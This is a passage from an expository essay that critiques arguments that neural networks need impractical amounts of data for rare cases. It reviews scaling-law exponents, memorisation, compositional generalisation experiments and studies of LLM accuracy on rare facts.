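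Take a rare case with frequency p. To get it right, the network has to shift its weights in one particular direction. In T examples the case comes up about pT times, and each time it pushes the weights the same way, so the total push is proportional to pT. The common examples push too, because the network never matches an answer that depends on a coin toss, even after it has correctly learned that the odds are 50:50. These pushes point in random directions. If the input has d dimensions, a random push has a component of about 1/√d in the direction that matters for the rare case. Random pushes partly cancel, so after T of them the total is only about √(T/d). The ratio of signal to noise is then

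pT / √(T/d) = p√(Td)

For the network to learn the case reliably, this ratio has to be at least about 1, so T must reach about 1/(d p²). If d is 1,000 and the case comes up once in a million examples, the network needs about a billion examples. A lookup table needs about a million, enough for the case to appear once.

Under Zipf's law, this halves the exponent, from (b−1)/b to (b−1)/(2b). At b = 2, halving the tail error takes 16 times as much data, compared with 4 times for the lookup table. At b = 1.25, it takes 1,024 times as much, compared with 32 times for the lookup table.

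The bound exceeds the plain requirement of 1/p examples only when p is below 1/d, so it adds nothing for moderately rare cases. With d = 1,000, the formula gives 10 examples for learning a case that occurs once in a hundred, but it takes about 100 examples to see that case at all. This limitation matters little because the situations that worry carmakers are much rarer than one in a thousand.

### Problems with the derivation

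Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua let the answers to the rare cases be arbitrary, for example by tossing a coin for each one. Knowing a thousand of the answers then doesn't help with the next, and no learner could know the answer to a case it hadn't seen. Most rare situations on the road are not like that. *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), their companion essay, shows an aeroplane on a road as an example from the tail. A system that brakes for large solid objects will brake for an aeroplane even if it has never seen one on a road. The essay also mentions drivable ground that looks like a hazard, and hazards that look drivable. These are closer to the arbitrary case, since what the system learned elsewhere may mislead it.

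The derivation lets the noise build up over all T steps, which is also doubtful. When a ReLU outputs zero, SGD makes no change to its incoming weights, so an example that leaves the unit off can't disturb what the unit has learned. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that a network can solve the task by constructing one. In that network, the units that handle rare cases have thresholds high enough that common inputs leave them off. Once training gets close to such a network, common examples stop disturbing those units, and the noise in their weights stops growing. Some noise would remain in the output offsets, which all cases share.

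The bound could still describe early training, when a freshly initialised network has many units on for any input. Switching the right ones off might take a long time. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't work out how long, and they report no experiment. In the companion essay they call their result a theorem and say they prove it rigorously, but the appendix only estimates the size of the signal and the noise and doesn't analyse how the network changes during training.

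They also attribute the difficulty to "fundamental information-theoretic limits", which would mean no method could avoid it. But Hutter's lookup table would learn each of their rare cases the first time it came up, since those cases have fixed answers. When Hutter added noise to the answers in his model, he found an extra error term but the same Zipf exponent, because his program keeps a separate record for each case, so noise in one record doesn't affect the others. If the extra data requirement is real, it comes from training shared weights with SGD, and a different training method might reduce it.

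The closest experiment is in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023). They trained a network, also with one layer of ReLUs, on 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with b = 1.4. Learning time was proportional to p^(−0.81), so a task a hundred times rarer took about 42 times as long to learn. Under the Mobileye bound, it would take 10,000 times as long. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the tasks had no ambiguous answers and they trained the network with Adam, a method that rescales each adjustment, on batches of 20,000 examples. Still, the experiment shows that a long tail alone doesn't produce the 1/p² requirement.

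According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), even the milder rule that learning time is proportional to 1/p only makes sense for SGD. *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD* (2025) also predicts different exponents for SGD and for the training methods it proposes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer their theory as an explanation of how slowly LLMs improve, but their main example is Chinchilla, a 2022 model that Google DeepMind trained with a variant of Adam, not SGD.

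### The claim of 10^20 times more data

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that "the Chinchilla law" has an exponent below 0.1. They calculate that with an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 takes 100^(1/0.1), or 10^20, times as much data. In *Driving The Long Tail*, they say that cutting it from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million takes 10^40 times as much data and 10^40 times as many parameters (adjustable values).

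The law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and L is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. The 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The data exponent is 0.28, so cutting the data term by a factor of 100 takes 100^(1/0.28), or about 10^7, times as much data. The essay's factor is about 10 trillion times larger.

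Exponents below 0.1 do appear in earlier studies. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reported them for language models, and so did Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. If each law held indefinitely, a hundredfold cut in the quantity it describes would take the following amounts of data:

| Study | Data exponent | Quantity that falls | Data for a hundredfold cut |
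|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* | 0.06 to 0.09 | Language-model loss | 10^22 to 10^33 times |
| Kaplan and colleagues | about 0.095 | The whole loss, with no floor | 10^21 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.28 | The part of the loss due to limited data | 10^7 times |

Most of the gap between 0.095 and 0.28 arises because Kaplan's exponent describes the total loss, while Hoffmann's describes only the part due to limited data. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their exponents jointly in a different formula, so the values aren't directly comparable with Kaplan's. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, Hoffmann's formula predicts a loss of 1.94, of which about 0.16 is due to limited data. Doubling the data would cut that 0.16 by 18% but the total by only 1.5%. Fitting a single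 power law to the total therefore gives a small exponent, largely because most of the total can't be reduced by adding data.

The floor also means that no amount of data could reduce the loss on text to 0.01. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua applied an exponent measured on that loss to a different quantity, the rate at which a car makes mistakes.

Loss and failure rate can differ greatly. In the Mobileye model, a network that has learned everything perfectly never gives a wrong answer, but it still has a loss of 0.69 on every common example because it can't predict a coin toss. A language model has the same kind of loss when it predicts the words of a receptionist who might begin a reply with "Certainly" or "Of course". Michaud and colleagues found that Pythia, a family of open language models, predicted most tokens with almost no loss, and that a minority of tokens with high losses accounted for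 most of the average loss.

The exponent also depends on the measure. *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) compares GPT-2 models of various sizes on legal text. As model size increased, cross-entropy loss fell with an exponent of 0.071, while a measure based on whether the right token was among the model's top 100 guesses fell with an exponent of 0.135. Halving the loss would take a model about 17,000 times larger, while halving the other measure would take one about 170 times larger. Neither measures how often a chatbot gives a harmful or useless answer.

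The corrected figure of 10^7 isn't precise either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the fit and found that both the floor and the data exponent were significantly off. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) describes the exponents for data and parameters as about equal, and if both are 0.34, the factor drops below 10^6. However, *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) concludes that current scaling laws, if anything, overestimate the gains from very long training on more data, which would raise the factor. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to small training runs and used it to predict runs with up to 50 times more compute. The predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew, which leaves little reason to trust an extrapolation over a factor of 10^7 and no reason to trust one over 10^20.

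Even with the corrected exponent, Premise 3 would hold if a system needed a hundredfold cut in the data term and could get it only from more data of the same kind. That cut would require a million or ten million times as much data. Starting from LeCun's 10^13 training tokens, even a factor of a million means 10^19, and nobody has that much text.

### Memorising rare cases

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argues in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner may have to memorise rare examples to get close to the best possible accuracy. By his definition, a network has memorised a training example's label if it predicts that label when trained on the example but would be unlikely to do so when trained without the example.

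The harp request appears once in the hotel's log. Storing the answer lets a system get the question right if another harpist arrives next year, and does little harm if the request was a fluke. A single example doesn't show which it was, so the system does best to store all its one-offs. In the Zipf model with b = 2, kinds that came up exactly once in the log account for half as many future requests as the unseen kinds do, so a lookup table that threw away its one-offs would make 50% more errors. The drawback, as the review *SoK* (2023) points out, is that mislabelled examples look just like useful rare ones, so a network is likely to memorise both.

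Feldman's result agrees with Premise 2 to the extent that it puts some cases out of reach for a system that hasn't seen them. But it applies to any learner, so evidence of memorisation in a network isn't evidence that some other kind of system would do better. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey of later work, says it's unclear how far the theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

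The assumption that cases are arbitrary is realistic for some facts, such as birthdays, because nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues apply the Good-Turing estimate to such facts. The share that appear only once in the training text indicates how many don't appear at all, and a model that answers questions about those missing facts can only guess. The researchers conclude that a model that has only been pretrained on text will get such facts wrong at a rate at least roughly equal to the share seen once. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should give wrong dates for about a fifth of birthdays or more. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) proved an earlier version of this result for models whose probabilities are accurate on average.

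Fridman had asked LeCun why LLMs hallucinate, and for arbitrary facts this explanation is better than the arithmetic about per-token errors. It doesn't favour LeCun's remedy, though, because a world model that predicts how objects move can't derive a birthday either. A system that hasn't learned a birthday has to look it up or say "I don't know", and Kalai and colleagues extended the estimate to allow for training data in which that is the answer.

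### Skills that cover many cases

Michaud and colleagues start from the same Zipf distribution as Hutter but apply it to skills. They assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn each skill. As the data grows, the network learns skills in order of frequency, and the remaining loss falls as D^(−(b−1)/b), the same exponent as for the lookup table. But a single skill covers many cases. For example, one skill they identified in a small language model is continuing a numerical sequence, which could apply to sequences that nobody has written down. The tail of skills may therefore be far shorter than the tail of cases.

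In their experiment with 500 tasks, the network learned each task fairly suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly. A smooth average can therefore hide the fact that a system does badly on one kind of case until it has enough data, and does well on it soon after. This makes the scaling curve a poor guide to when a chatbot will be able to handle a particular rare question.

Michaud and colleagues have weaker evidence about real language models. The loss of the Pythia models fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, which implies b = 1.083 under their theory. When they grouped the smallest model's predictions by the parts of the network that seemed to produce them, the group sizes gave a b of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Most tokens also became easier to predict at several model sizes, which suggests that predicting them takes several skills. They admit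 that they treated skills as independent, and that a hierarchy in which some skills depend on others could make more sense.

*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists later studies in which prerequisites, or combinations of simpler tasks, determine the order of learning. *Physics of Skill Learning* calculates that if a network learns skills one after another at a steady pace, the exponent for training steps rises to b−1. At b = 1.25, halving the loss would then take 16 times as many steps instead of 32 times as many.

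Shared structure can make an even bigger difference. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, 2025) generated data from an artificial grammar, in which a few rules combine in layers to produce a huge number of sequences. Some rules were common and others rare, with frequencies that followed Zipf's law. When networks had to classify the sequences, the error eventually fell with the same exponent as the lookup table's. When they had to predict the next token, which is what LLMs do, the layered structure determined the exponent, and Zipf's law affected only the details of the curve.

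In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) then predicted the exponents for real text from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance and how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. The predictions had no adjustable constants and matched the results of training small models on two datasets. Neither quantity measures how heavy the tail is, so LLMs may improve slowly for reasons that have little to do with rare cases.

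That weakens Mobileye's explanation further. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that b = 1.25 gives an exponent of exactly 0.1 in their formula, close to what they take the measured value to be. But one can match almost any small exponent by choosing b. For natural language they suggest b = 2, which gives 0.25, well above the figure they attribute to Chinchilla but close to the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found. The closeness to 0.28 is probably a coincidence, since Hutter's word counts put b near 1.

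### Choosing what to learn from

All these calculations assume that examples arrive at random, so a case that comes up once in a million requests takes about a million requests to find. Developers can do better by choosing which examples to train on. In *Beyond neural scaling laws* (2022), Sorscher and colleagues showed that in theory the error can fall exponentially with the size of the training set if developers can rank examples well and discard the least useful. In tests on three standard image collections, including ImageNet, they found that the error fell faster than a power law.

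For example, suppose the hotel wants to know the room temperature at which guests start to complain. If it tries temperatures at random, its uncertainty after T trials is roughly proportional to 1/T. If it always tries the middle of the range still in doubt, the uncertainty halves with every trial. This works because a single threshold explains all the answers, so the hotel learns from each trial about temperatures it hasn't tried.

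*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score examples one by one can't beat the power law when they discard about 70% or more of the data. Pruning also only selects from examples that somebody has already collected, so it saves training time but can't add a request that no guest has made.

Mobileye's tool Meteor is meant to get around this. As Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe it, Meteor examines a failure of the current driving model and proposes a cause in words, such as the model missing pedestrians whose legs or head are hidden. It then searches a database of driving video for similar scenes and checks whether the model fails on those too. If it does, the scenes are added to the training data, along with artificial video if there isn't enough real footage.

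They have good reason to concentrate on such failures. A car that always fails to recognise a fallen motorcyclist may still have an excellent average record, because the situation is so rare that it barely affects the average. For the same reason, ordinary training does almost nothing to correct the error. They conclude that the tail is huge but "enumerable" with the right tools. That would seriously challenge Premise 3, but they give no error rates before and after using Meteor. The search also starts from failures on the training set, so it may never find a danger that is missing from the data and that nobody thinks to describe.

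If the cases are independent, choosing which examples to collect helps only modestly. Suppose the hotel could order examples of specific kinds of request, starting with the most common. Covering the first n kinds would take n examples, and the share of requests left uncovered would be proportional to n^(−(b−1)). Halving that share would take twice as many examples at b = 2, compared with 4 times as many under random sampling. At b = 1.25 it would take 16 times as many, compared with 32. Covering rare requests would therefore still take many examples, and someone would have to write the answer for each one.

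The pessimistic results therefore depend on two assumptions, that cases are independent and that sampling is passive, and the first matters more when the tail is heavy. A hotel that gets requests in 50 languages about 2,000 different things faces 100,000 combinations. A system that has to learn each combination separately needs 100,000 examples, even if its training set is perfectly chosen. It may need only about 2,050 if it can combine what it learns about languages with what it learns about requests. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a network can combine rare examples it has memorised in this way, so a single request about a harp could help with requests about harps in all 50 languages.

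## Controlled experiments with known training data

If a chatbot answers a question in Portuguese about storing a harp, it may have combined what it learned about harps with what it learned about Portuguese, or the same question may have been in its training data. It's hard to tell which, because the training data contain trillions of tokens and developers rarely publish them. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the training data themselves, leaving out certain cases, and testing the model on those. This is the most direct way to test Premise 2, that a network is reliable only on cases like those in its training data. But the tasks in these experiments are far simpler than driving or conversation.

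### A verb that appeared only by itself

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni built the best-known early test, called SCAN, for *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). A network had to turn commands in simplified English into sequences of actions, such as "walk twice" into WALK WALK. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises the results for three ways of dividing the commands between training and testing. When Lake and Baroni divided them at random, the networks were almost perfect. The networks did very badly when the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, and when a word that had appeared only on its own in training was combined with other words.

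That word was "jump". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) explains that the training set paired "jump" with JUMP but never used it in a longer command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appeared in many kinds of command. Anyone who can follow "walk twice" can follow "jump twice", but the networks mostly couldn't. Lake and Baroni thought this was probably one reason networks need very large training sets.

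One weakness of the test is that "jump" always stands alone in the training set, so a network that treats this as a rule has fitted the data correctly. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. In the same year, Lake, Baroni and a colleague ran a fairer version that only rearranged familiar words, as in "jump around right". The networks did considerably better on it, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned to compose.

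Lake and Baroni got a much better result in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023). They trained a standard transformer on many small tasks in which the words changed meaning from task to task, so it had to infer each word's meaning from a few examples and combine it with the others. The earlier failures were therefore at least partly due to what the networks were trained on.

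### Ten factors with ten values each

Suppose a driving scene has ten factors, such as the weather, the road surface and the object ahead, and each factor has ten possible values. That gives 10^10 different scenes but only 100 factor values.

If all the scenes are equally likely, a learner that matches whole scenes will have covered at most 0.01% of them after a million examples. A learner that treats the factors separately only has to see the 100 values, and each example shows it ten of them. The chance that a particular value is missing from n random examples is 0.9^n, so the expected number of missing values is

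100 × 0.9^n

which is about 0.003 for n = 100. A hundred examples will almost certainly include every value. A neural network needs to see a value more than once, but even if it needs 100 sightings of each, about 1,500 examples are enough.

Suppose that thick fog, a loose horse and a police officer directing traffic each appear in one scene in 1,000, independently of one another. All three then appear together in one scene in a billion. The learner that matches whole scenes needs about a billion examples to see that combination once, while the learner that composes sees each of the three about ten times in 10,000 examples.

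Composing doesn't help with a part that is extremely rare. If a kind of object appears in one scene in a billion, both learners need about a billion examples to see it. The parts may also interact. For example, ice changes how early a car has to brake for a horse. The learner has to cover 4,500 pairs if any two values can interact, or 120,000 triples if any three can. Both numbers are still tiny compared with 10^10.

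*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) makes the same point about tasks. The number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps, so a system can't learn each one from scratch.

### New combinations

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained networks on videos of simple physics. (This is a different Kang from the one whose networks drifted towards a constant answer far from their data.) In the test of new combinations, each video shows a red ball and four other objects falling and colliding. The four are of different types, chosen from eight that include jars, bars and standing sticks, which gives 70 possible combinations. The researchers reserved ten combinations for testing and made 100,000 videos of each combination they trained on. Given the first frame, the network generated the rest, and people judged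 whether the result was physically plausible.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Videos in training | Implausible, familiar combinations | Implausible, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 0.6 million | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3 million | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 6 million | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 6 million | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest set contain every pair of object types. A network that learned how each pair interacts, and could put those interactions together, would have done well on all 70 combinations. The network tested failed on two-thirds of the new videos, so it needed far more combinations than it takes to cover every pair. Even after training on 60 of the 70 combinations, it failed five times as often on new combinations as on familiar ones.

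Kang and his co-authors conclude that developers should add more varied combinations rather than simply more videos. Their table can't fully separate the two effects, because the variety of combinations and the number of videos both increased tenfold. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied them separately in experiments with images and found that the variety of combinations mattered, while the amount of data alone did not. They also proved that a network can generalise perfectly from a few combinations if it represents each combination as a sum of separate components, one for each concept.

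*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports the clearest positive result. Each task is a small mathematical function made by adding a few simpler functions, called modules, at various strengths. The network receives an input and a description of the mixture, and has to compute the function's output. With 16 modules and up to three per task, there are 696 possible sets of modules, not counting the different strengths.

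They trained ordinary feedforward networks, without special structure for composition, and tested them on tasks left out of training. With enough training tasks and a large enough network, the predictions accounted for 95% or more of the variation in the correct outputs. This held whether each task was described by a list of modules, a sentence or a set of worked examples. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks.

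Larger networks did better, which is surprising because they also have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues point out that memorising every task requires a network that grows exponentially with the number of modules in each task. They proved that a network that composes can approximate all the tasks with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but not that training will find such a network. By contrast, *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes an earlier study, from 2022, that fine-tuned language models to translate sentences into formal queries. Their performance on new combinations generally stayed flat or fell as the models got larger.

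Redhardt and colleagues' success depends on how well training covers the modules. Each module has to appear, and the modules can't fall into groups that never mix. If modules 1 to 8 appear only with one another, and so do modules 9 to 16, several different rules fit the training data equally well but give different results for mixtures of the two groups. Making a few modules especially common did not hurt performance, but making a few especially rare noticeably reduced it. This is a serious qualification for the long-tail argument, because a road scene may be rare precisely because it contains a rare object.

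The most negative study is *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025). In chain-of-thought reasoning, a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The researchers used two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, turning APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, turning APPLE into PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, so there are four possible ordered pairs.

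The models got 100% of problems right when they had practised the pair of operations used in the test. When they had practised three of the pairs and were tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right. Their written reasoning was correct, but their final answers were nearly always wrong. In another test, the models had practised two different operations in one order and had to apply them in the other. They wrote the wrong steps but got the right answer every time, because the order doesn't affect the result.

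Zhao and colleagues got similar results with models ranging from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and found the same trends when they fine-tuned two existing models with 8 and 14 billion. This weakens the usual objection that their models are very small. A stronger objection is that the models were trained on only three combinations. Training on so few does little to push a network towards a general rule for combining operations, and Kang's network also did badly until it had seen many more. Zhao's models quickly learned the missing pair when it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data, so fixing such a gap takes little data if someone knows what is missing.

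They also prove a theorem about new cases, but it adds little. It limits the average error to at most the training error, plus a small term for sampling, plus 2B times the distance between the training and test distributions, where B is the largest possible error on a single case and the distance runs from 0 to 1. When every test problem uses a combination that was missing from training, the distance is 1 and the limit is at least twice the largest possible error, so the theorem allows failure on new combinations but doesn't predict it.

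### Reinforcement learning on combined skills

In these experiments, the networks learned by imitating correct outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model makes its own attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to a reward, such as a correct final answer. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether RL teaches language models to combine skills they already have. They invented functions that transform strings and made sure the model knew each one before RL began. RL then taught it to apply one function to the result of another, including pairs it had not practised. This ability also transferred to a different kind of task, where the model knew only the individual skills. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

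LeCun told Manyika that fine-tuning gets ridiculously expensive because experts have to write the answers. RL needs a way to check the final answer, but not an expert's worked solution. If RL also teaches a model to combine skills, developers can cover many rare problems without paying for an answer to each one. That weakens Premise 3 for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the result. It weakens the premise less for the hotel's guests, whose questions often have no answer that a program can verify.

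*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* also reports that RL improves performance on unfamiliar combinations of familiar steps, while fine-tuning on worked examples often keeps a model close to the examples. However, practising skills separately is usually not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), RL on individual mathematics skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem required two of them together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but practice on separate skills carried over less well to combined tasks.

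Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled all of a model's training. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems that they had generated. The same calculation could appear in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. In one experiment, the first stage of training included problems of up to 20 operations in a common setting, but only the simplest two-operation problems in a rare one. RL then used both settings equally.

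When the rare setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the original training data, RL failed to transfer the model's ability to it. At 1% or more, the model learned to solve problems in the rare setting, even ones with 20 operations. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise developers to include simple examples of many rare subjects, at a density of about 1%, and to rely on RL for the harder ones.

That would cover only part of a long tail, because a training set has room for at most 100 subjects at 1% each, and the hotel has several thousand rare kinds of request. The experiment also kept the total amount of data fixed, so it can't show whether the model needed 1% of the data or a certain number of examples. A larger training set could cover many more subjects if a fixed number is enough, but not if the threshold is a percentage.

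### Longer problems

A problem can also be new because it has more steps than any in training. The early SCAN networks failed at this, and so did Zhao's models. After training on strings of four letters, Zhao's models couldn't handle strings of three or five. They tended to add or remove letters so that their reasoning was the same length as in training.

RL has produced better results here too. Yuan and colleagues found that their model could handle compositions of more than two functions after training only on shorter ones. The study's data page on Hugging Face, *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, lists RL training sets of 500,000 problems each at levels 1 and 2, and a test set at level 8.

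*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the same idea to larger models and mathematics problems. It joined existing problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. It trained some models on pairs of joined problems and others only on the original problems, then tested them all on chains of three.

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy without practice on pairs | Accuracy after practice on pairs |
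|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

Practice on pairs helped models of every size, not just tiny ones, but the best model still got about one chain in five wrong.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reported a less favourable result on chains of three to five algebra problems. RL greatly improved performance if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model already had the skills for each part. According to the study, this is in tension with Yuan's results.

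Zhang's experiments suggest a possible explanation. In a separate test, the model's original training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. It sometimes solved problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost never those with 15 to 20. RL on the 11-to-14 range improved performance on both groups of longer problems. RL on problems that were too easy or too hard did not bring the same gains. If a model never succeeds, RL has nothing to reward. Yuan's model practised on pairs, while *Select and Improve* started with chains of at least three, which may have been too hard without the worked examples.

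Zhang and colleagues measured these gains by giving the model 128 attempts and checking whether at least one was completely correct, including the intermediate steps. Improvements reached 42 percentage points. This is good evidence that RL taught the model something it couldn't do before, but weak evidence that the model is reliable. A self-driving car approaching a loose horse has only one attempt. A chatbot can make use of 128 attempts only if something can pick out the correct one, a process LeCun would call search.

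The difficulty of a problem depends on its structure as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines several given numbers to reach a target. After RL, models could handle more numbers than in training and arrange the calculation in new ways. They learned balanced calculations, which divide the work fairly evenly between two parts, earlier than long, unbalanced ones. Some unbalanced arrangements remained difficult even when the number of levels was the same, so a developer who tested only for length would miss this weakness.

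### Values outside the training range

Networks do worst when a quantity such as speed goes beyond its range in training. Kang and colleagues tested this with three kinds of motion: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling as it moves sideways. The models received three frames, enough to work out the speeds, and generated the rest of a 32-frame video. The researchers measured how far the balls' speeds in the generated frames differed from the correct ones.

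On videos of motion at constant speed, a model with 22.5 million parameters trained on 30,000 videos had an average error of 0.022 within the training range. With 310 million parameters and 3 million videos, the error fell to 0.012. This is nearly perfect, because the method of measuring speed gives an error of 0.010 even on a correct video. Outside the training range, the larger model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error within the range.

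More data of the same kind did not reliably reduce error outside the training range. For a model with 90 million parameters, that error was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better. This supports Premise 3 for cases of this kind and agrees with the finding that ReLU networks don't learn the right curve outside the range of their training data.

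Kang and colleagues also trained a model on balls with speeds of 1.0 to 1.25 and 3.75 to 4.0, then showed it balls with speeds in between. The balls in its videos sped up or slowed down towards one of the trained ranges, although a ball moving freely should keep its speed. The speeds in between are inside the convex hull of the training data, like the hotel's party of 15, but the model still failed. It got most of them right when the gap was smaller. Filling in part of the gap also helped, even with the same total number of videos. For collisions, the model handled holes in the middle of the training region well but made large errors outside it.

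The researchers attribute these failures to the models copying the closest training case. In one experiment, a model trained only on fast balls moving to the right made slow balls move too fast. When the researchers added mirror-image videos, in which fast balls moved to the left, a slow ball moving to the right occasionally turned around, which no law of motion would make it do. The researchers suggest that the model had matched the slow ball to a mirrored video.

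They also tested which features determine the closest training case. They trained the model on red balls and blue squares, then showed it a blue ball, which turned into a blue square. A red square turned into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 tests. Across similar tests, colour mattered most, followed by size, speed and then shape. A person would probably expect an object to keep its shape whatever its colour. The training videos fit that rule, but they fit equally well with the rule that blue things are squares.

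This is the strongest support for Premise 2 in the controlled experiments, because it shows both the failure and what the network did instead. But the models did more than copy. In some training videos a blue square moved while a red ball stayed still, and in others the ball bounced off a wall while the square stayed still. A model trained on both kinds of video could correctly show the two objects moving at once. It could also combine a collision between two balls with a bounce off a wall. It seems to have learned parts of events that it could combine, as long as the speeds and sizes were familiar.

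Some errors also came from the pictures themselves. When a ball was almost exactly the width of a gap, the pixels didn't show clearly whether it would fit through, so no model could reliably predict the outcome from that video alone.

Later video models look much better. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) says that Veo 3, Google's video generator, can show a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) agrees that leading models produce physically coherent scenes, but says it's unclear whether an apple in a generated video falls because the model has learned the dynamics or because the prompt asked for it to fall. *World Models: A Comprehensive Survey of Architectures, Methodologies, Reasoning Paradigms, and Applications*, a June 2026 survey, concludes that video models learn regularities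 that usually match physics but don't enforce physical laws.

These later observations don't overturn Kang's result, because commercial models may have been trained on many videos of bouncing basketballs. They do show that a model can be useful without learning exact laws if its training data covers a wide enough range. Speeds on a road have practical limits, so a developer can cover nearly all of them. It is harder to cover the range of every quantity that might matter in an accident, and all their combinations.

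### What toy experiments leave out

Redhardt and colleagues have a list of the modules in their experiments, so they can make sure that each one appears often enough and with enough others. No such list exists for driving or conversation. A developer may not realise that the training videos show horses only in daylight, or that the way a horse moves should count as a factor. Redhardt and colleagues say that how to identify training data that would support composition in the real world is still an open question.

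The researchers also gave four practical image generators prompts that combined several concepts, and tried to read the concepts from the models' internal activity with a simple linear formula. Models did better on combinations when the formula worked better. This suggests that practical models also rely on separate representations of the individual concepts, but it is only a correlation, and the test doesn't show which combinations were in the models' training data.

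Narrow training also makes negative results hard to apply to LLMs. The models Zhao trained from scratch were trained only on strings of letters and two operations, while an LLM is trained on text in which people combine ideas in many ways, and it may have learned to combine ideas more generally. Yuan's transfer result gives some reason to expect this. Finding out how far this ability extends requires testing frontier models on new tasks, even though nobody can control their training data as closely.

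The positive results have a different limitation. Their standards of success are low compared with what LeCun demands of a car, and a network can be much better than a lookup table on new combinations but still fail far too often to drive. Redhardt's threshold allows 5% of the variation to remain unexplained, Kang's best model produced implausible videos for one new combination in ten, and the best model in *Composition-RL* failed on about a fifth of the three-part problems.

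## Language and vision models on rare facts, concepts and prompts

Researchers can't fully control an LLM's training data, but they can count what it contains for some open models. For each fact, they count the training documents that mention it, then plot the model's accuracy against that count. If accuracy falls as facts get rarer, that supports Premise 2, that a network is reliable only on cases like those in its training data. The main difficulty is that rare things may also be harder or less well documented.

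### Facts that few documents mention

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' accuracy on trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in their training data. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", a document was relevant if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest model tested, a version of the open model BLOOM with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. On average, each tenfold increase in documents added about 10 percentage points.

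The count is rough. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 of these documents and found that only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

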